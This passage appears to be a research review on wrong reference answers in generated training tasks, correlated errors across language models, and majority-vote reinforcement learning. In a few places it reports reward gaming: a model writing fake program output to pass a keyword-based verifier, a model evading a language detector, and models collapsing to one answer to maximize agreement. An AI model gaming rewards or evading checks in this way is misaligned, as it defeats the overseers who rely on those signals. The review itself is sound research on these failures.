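The filter may have contributed, because it selects solutions by their final answer alone. Of the 840 training solutions that the researchers could analyse, 11% listed a value above the limit and still reached the expected total. The examples used to plant the misreading may also have contributed, because they always included the limit in the list. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

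Similar errors appeared in the Python half, though less consistently. The model learned that remainders with mixed signs often need the divisor added, but it also added the divisor when the division was exact, answering 9 for `-90 % 9` instead of 0. Some of these errors also appeared in one seed of the control run, so the corrective tasks can't be their only cause.

A test that covers only the cases the model used to get wrong would miss all of this. After six rounds, the best run scored 88% on those cases, but the model's most likely answer was correct on 23 of the 50 items without the limit, down from 37.

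### Asking for the missing cases

One possible remedy is to train on lists that don't contain the limit, so Chauhan and colleagues changed half of the "at most" requests to ask for such lists. Over nine rounds of generation, the planted model produced 2,061 checkable tasks from these requests, and all of them still had the limit in the list.

The model often put the condition into the specification instead. Some specifications stated an assumption that the call then violated, such as "assuming no value is exactly n". Others changed the definition, for example by adding "the cap value itself does not count". Counting only the values below the limit is then correct, so the task is consistent and its answer key is right, but it rewards the habit the researchers wanted to remove.

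To test whether the planting was responsible, they gave the same requests to the original model for one round. It left the limit out in 27% of its checkable tasks, so the complete absence of such lists came from the planting. But the original model also rewrote specifications. Of its 124 tasks that still contained the limit, 31 added an assumption and 36 changed the definition. Neither model did this on the ordinary "at most" requests, so the rewriting seems to come from the wording of the new requests rather than from the misreading, even though the result favours the misreading.

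The researchers had also planned to recognise the new tasks automatically. `x < n` and `x <= n` give the same count if the limit isn't in the list, so they selected tasks on which the keys from the two models agreed. But the keys agreed because the original model had followed the rewritten specifications, and none of the selected tasks had the requested property. In one run, 54 to 88 of these tasks entered training in each round. After three rounds, right answers reached only 10% and 14% in the two runs with the new requests, compared with 28% and 58% without them.

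The remedy is therefore still untested. Reading the list in each call would have revealed the problem immediately, and a script could generate the missing cases without a model.

### From a planted misreading to a real one

These results come from one small model, two seeds and at most six rounds. In the "at most" and "k-th smallest" runs, most rounds had fewer than 500 training examples. The misreadings came from uniform templates, and real ones are probably less regular. Each task required the output of a single function call, with no tools, no database and no user to ask for clarification. In a tool task, an agent might notice an odd result and reconsider.

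The original model's key is also better than any a developer would normally have. Chauhan and colleagues knew which misreading they had planted and took the key from a model without it. Even that model sometimes counted from zero when finding the k-th smallest value, on 5% to 8% of such tasks in the strongly planted runs and 26% to 34% in the weakly planted ones. A developer who uses a second model as solver doesn't know which mistakes the two models share.

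### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, 349 models agreed on 42% of shared errors, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

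Voting among models can't remove mistakes that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Programs show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), agents from five systems wrote 48 programs for one missile-defence specification, and each program ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs from several vendors made the same geometrical error of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Taking the majority output of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the worst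 trios still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't remove an error that at least two of the three programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared the actual benefit of voting among programs with the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the expected benefit, and voting among five from a mixture of models achieved 44%. Failures were more alike on edge cases, such as inputs at the boundary of what a problem allows. A price exactly equal to the limit is a similar case.

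### What a second model family adds

Using a model from a second family helps for some purposes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that checking solutions with a model from another family improved accuracy more than checking within the same family. Strong models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from their own family.

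But errors can be almost as correlated across model families as within them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. In a larger test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. Some of those problems may have wrong reference answers, but for the rest, choosing a different solver from this pool would not have helped.

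Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that explains why lower correlation may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims:

| Change | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
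|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| A second model with less similar errors | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| A second model that accepts only 10% of false claims | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations, which are averages within and across families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. The measured share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model would usually be better than one that merely comes from another company.

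A solver used to filter tasks should be judged by how often it confirms a wrong reference answer. Suppose the task writer misreads 100 instructions and a second model also gets 40 of those tasks wrong. If its wrong answer matches the reference in 60% of those 40 cases, it confirms 24 of the 100 wrong references. That would be far better than using the task writer as its own solver, since the planted model repeated its "at most" misreading in 75% to 92% of answers. The 40 is invented and the 60% comes from multiple-choice questions, so the real figure could be quite different.

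A developer can measure this by giving candidate solvers tasks with known wrong references and counting how many each one confirms. Choosing a solver by its model family is a poor substitute for that test. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The second stage helped most, by 10.0 percentage points, where its errors differed most from those of the judge it replaced. The gain was 3.0 points where their errors were most alike, but the comparison covers only six set-ups.

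## Majority votes as training labels: when wrong answers cancel out

No filter catches every wrong reference answer, so the amount of harm the rest do in training matters. The model with the planted misreading kept that misreading when its own programs supplied the answer keys. In mathematics, however, models often improve when they train on their own most common answers, even if most of those answers are wrong.

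In majority-vote training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, collected six comparisons from earlier work in which training on these labels produced 55% to 100% of the improvement that correct labels gave. In their own experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, the most common answer was right on only 34% of the problems in the first training step.

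Training on majority votes can correct wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues tested 66 hard problems on which the majority was wrong before training. After 20 steps it was right on 13, while drawing new samples without training would be expected to change only about five. The usual explanation, by contrast, considers one problem at a time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes its probability towards 1, so a wrong majority should only become more entrenched.

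### One update from many problems

Wilson and colleagues look at the whole training step instead. A step uses a batch of B problems. Each problem *i* contributes a gradient, which is a direction in which to change the model's parameters:

g_i = Σ_j A_ij ∇ log π(y_ij | x_i)

Here y_ij is the model's *j*-th attempt at problem x_i, and A_ij is positive if that attempt did better than its group's average. The batch update G is the sum of all the g_i, and it changes parameters that the model uses for every problem.

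A problem's own gradient therefore has little effect on how the model's output on that problem changes. It accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 to 128 problems. In the first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct attempt. By a first-order estimate, the update based on majority votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems, because of the gradients from the other problems in the batch.

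### Shrinkage and misdirection

The update from votes can differ from the update that correct labels would give in length or in direction. Wilson and colleagues separate the two:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_correct + E

The shrinkage, β, is the share of the correct update lost through voting. E is the component perpendicular to the correct update, and its relative length, R = ‖E‖ / ‖G_correct‖, is the misdirection. Shrinkage mostly acts like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection changes what the model learns.

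Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong. Then

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

The typical length of one problem's error is s_e, and that of its correct gradient is s_g. The alignment ρ_e is roughly the average cosine between the errors of different problems, and ρ_g is the same for their correct gradients. Alignment is 0 if the vectors share no common direction and 1 if they all point the same way.

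A two-dimensional example shows why it matters whether errors align. Suppose every label moves the model one unit east, and the quarter of labels that are wrong also move it two units north or south. Unrelated errors each move it north or south at random, while shared errors all move it north.

| Problems in the batch | Distance east | Typical distance off course, unrelated errors | Distance off course, shared error |
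|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 4 (14°) | 8 (27°) |
| 64 | 64 | 8 (7°) | 32 (27°) |
| 256 | 256 | 16 (4°) | 128 (27°) |

The sum of unrelated errors grows with the square root of the batch size, more slowly than the signal, so a larger batch reduces their effect on the direction of the update. It doesn't reduce the effect of an error the examples share, because that error grows as fast as the signal.

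Real gradients from correct labels are much less aligned than in this example. Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ_g of about 0.02, so the cancellation is slower. If errors are unrelated, the formula gives a misdirection of about 40% of the single-problem value for a batch of 256, and about 22% for a batch of 1,024.

### Why random flips leave the direction unchanged

Random mistakes in the reward are the simplest case of unrelated errors. If each reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability ε, its expected value is

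(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε, so the expected update is (1 − 2ε) G_correct. At a flip rate of 30%, the update keeps 40% of its length and points in the same direction. The result holds for any rate below one half, provided that the algorithm doesn't also divide by the group's standard deviation.

The corollary describes only the average update, and faulty rewards do more harm in actual training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such rewards. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when the rewards were flipped on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flips on 30% of the questions, where the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores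 by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

### Measurements on five models

To compare directions, Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates from votes and from correct labels on the same attempts. Even two updates from correct labels differ if they come from different problems, so the researchers split the problems into halves and used that difference as a benchmark. They then estimated the cosine between the average updates as

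c = X / √(YZ)

X compares votes on one half with correct labels on the other, Y compares correct labels on both halves, and Z compares votes on both halves. A value of 1 means the two kinds of label move the model in the same direction on average. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.

| Model | Correct labels on both halves (Y) | Votes and correct labels (X) | Estimated c, with 95% interval |
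|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The agreement is strong, but the evidence is weaker for the Llama models, and a cosine of 0.92 still means an angle of about 23°. The voting errors were no more aligned than the gradients from a random reward.

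These comparisons exclude problems where every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, because correct labels give no gradient there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 problems. Voting can still reward attempts at those problems, and including them raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, although the estimated average direction hardly changed.

### The same number of errors, selected by a rule

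Wilson and colleagues also deliberately changed some of the correct rewards, either at random or by a length-based rule that marked the longest correct attempts as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the estimated cosine similarity with the correct update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of rewards changed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
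| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the rule turned the update slightly away from the correct direction, while random changes left it intact. (The random figure at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval.)

The error rate makes a great difference in the last column, so Wilson and colleagues go too far in concluding that the coherence of errors matters and their rate doesn't. Coherence also isn't enough to cause serious harm. An off-the-shelf reward model had errors at least as aligned as those from the length rule, yet its update had a cosine of 0.98 with the correct one. The size of the errors matters too, as the formula implies.

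*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested shared errors in full training runs on arithmetic. When the verifier passed every answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write fake program output and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Rejecting every correct answer in English only delayed training. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other evaded the language detector. The worst errors were therefore those that rewarded a wrong behaviour the model could learn to repeat.

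### Correct labels still end ahead

Majority-vote labels and correct labels produced similar updates at each step, but correct labels led to a better model. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of label and tested it on MATH-500 after 20 steps. Majority-vote labels raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from correct labels. But they raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while correct labels raised it to 84.5%. Training on majority votes mainly made the model more likely to give an answer it already favoured.

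Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't clearly close the gap, so misdirection within single steps probably isn't the main cause. Errors from different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for correct labels), so they could build up over a run, but the researchers measured only nine steps.

### When the popular answer is wrong

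Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a wrong majority can reinforce itself. Training on the popular wrong answer makes it more common, which increases its share of the next vote. They call this false-popular mode collapse.

One remedy gives extra votes to attempts that pass a check. A second model reads the problem and the attempt, writes a Python program to recompute the answer, and runs it. If the output matches the attempt's answer, that attempt counts as several votes (five in the best setting). Suppose 40 attempts give a wrong answer and none pass, while 12 give the right answer and eight of those pass. The right answer then wins by 44 votes to 40. But if two of the wrong attempts also pass, the wrong answer wins by 48 to 44.

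Each model trained on the test problems without seeing the answers. The first three rows are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The results on logic puzzles, in which some characters always lie, are for a different model of the same size.

| Test | Before training | Plain votes | Votes weighted by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
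| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 52.1% | 48.6% | 78.5% |

The weighted vote beat the plain vote in all 15 comparisons of models and mathematics tests, but its five-point gain on AIME amounts to only one or two of the 30 problems. Plain voting still greatly improved the mathematics scores. It left the model worse than before only on the logic puzzles, where the 3.5-point loss was too small to call a collapse.

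The check must also be reasonably reliable. It was right about 73% of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. A 0.5-billion-parameter verifier often just printed the answer from the attempt, and the results were worse than with plain votes.

### Votes that help and then harm

Longer runs provide stronger evidence of collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes as labels on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 difficult problems. At first the model improved about as fast as with correct labels, but its test scores peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. By then, it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximizes agreement without solving the problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained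 with majority voting.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tried many settings with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In 600-step runs, training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more.

These findings are partly compatible with the gradient account. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps, and most of the collapses in the other studies came later. A model that gives the same answer to every problem also has a shared error, which is harmful by their criterion. In one experiment by He and colleagues, training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still improved scores on other tests, so useful changes can transfer between problems even when the labels are wrong.

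But the gradient account doesn't explain why the errors become shared. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the accumulated error grew more slowly than the accumulated correct update. If that continued, the error would shrink relative to the correct update, so something must make later errors more alike.

Batch size may contribute. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, and He and colleagues used 32 when they varied the size of the training set. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal outweighs the differences between problems only above 37 to 66 problems, depending on the model. In line with this, He and colleagues saw earlier collapse with very small mini-batches, and three of seven models collapsed within 22 steps at the smallest size. But training eventually degraded in nearly all of their settings.

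Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model returns to the same problems, and recommend fresh and varied ones. But the small, heavily repeated sets were the ones on which training stayed stable. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem in a small set, so all its attempts get the same reward and it stops learning.

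They also found that labels from a fixed copy of the original model made training more stable with similar results. However, Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, labels from the original model delivered 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for labels from the current model. These findings are compatible, since fixed labels may slow learning while preventing a wrong majority from reinforcing itself.

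### Wrong references in generated tool tasks

None of these gradient measurements involved tool tasks, so applying the criterion to tool tasks extrapolates from mathematics. The references in a generated task set are also usually fixed, which rules out the feedback loop but may make the labels less useful as the model changes.

If the analogy holds, isolated wrong references may be tolerable in training. Suppose one reference in a batch returns the wrong order, another misspells a hotel's name and a third adds up an invoice incorrectly. These errors have little in common, and sound tasks dominate the update. A reference that no attempt matches does even less damage, because it produces no gradient.

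Mistakes don't cancel out when the task writer misreads a tool or policy. If the writer believes that customers can return pending orders, every returns task in that shop may reward an agent for trying to return one, and no other task teaches the agent the shop's actual rule. The overall update could still look nearly correct if the shop supplies only a small share of the batch.

Some errors that look isolated are also shared. The reference program for "Return my latest order" settled a tie by taking the first item. If a model writes thousands of programs that settle ties this way, whether the task concerns orders, flights or songs, an agent could learn that rule across all the environments.

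Repeated solving may even leave the more harmful errors behind. Agent-World's rule, for example, should remove odd slips far more reliably than natural misreadings, but the slips are the errors most likely to cancel out in training anyway. An audit should therefore count the wrong references and also check whether they share causes, because ten with different causes may matter less than five that misread the same policy.

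### Why a test set is less forgiving

A test has no batch update in which errors can cancel. If a model would pass a share *a* of the tasks under correct grading, and each verdict flips at random with probability ε, its expected score is

ε + (1 − 2ε)a

This is the same expression as for the training reward, but here nothing removes the constant or makes the scaling harmless. With 10% of verdicts flipped, true scores of 95% and 90% are measured as 86% and 82%. Adding more tasks with the same error rate reduces the random variation in these figures but not their bias.

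Random flips at least preserve the order of the models on average. Wrong references may not, because some models are more likely to match them. Suppose 10% of the references in a test are wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks passed | 95% | 90% |
| Tasks with wrong references passed | 0% | 60% |
| Reported score | 85.5% | 87.0% |

Model B scores higher because it often makes the same mistakes as the references. Correcting the airline tasks of τ-bench, for example, moved GPT-5 from last to first among three models. An error rate that is acceptable in a training set can therefore be far too high for a test, especially when the models differ by only a few points.
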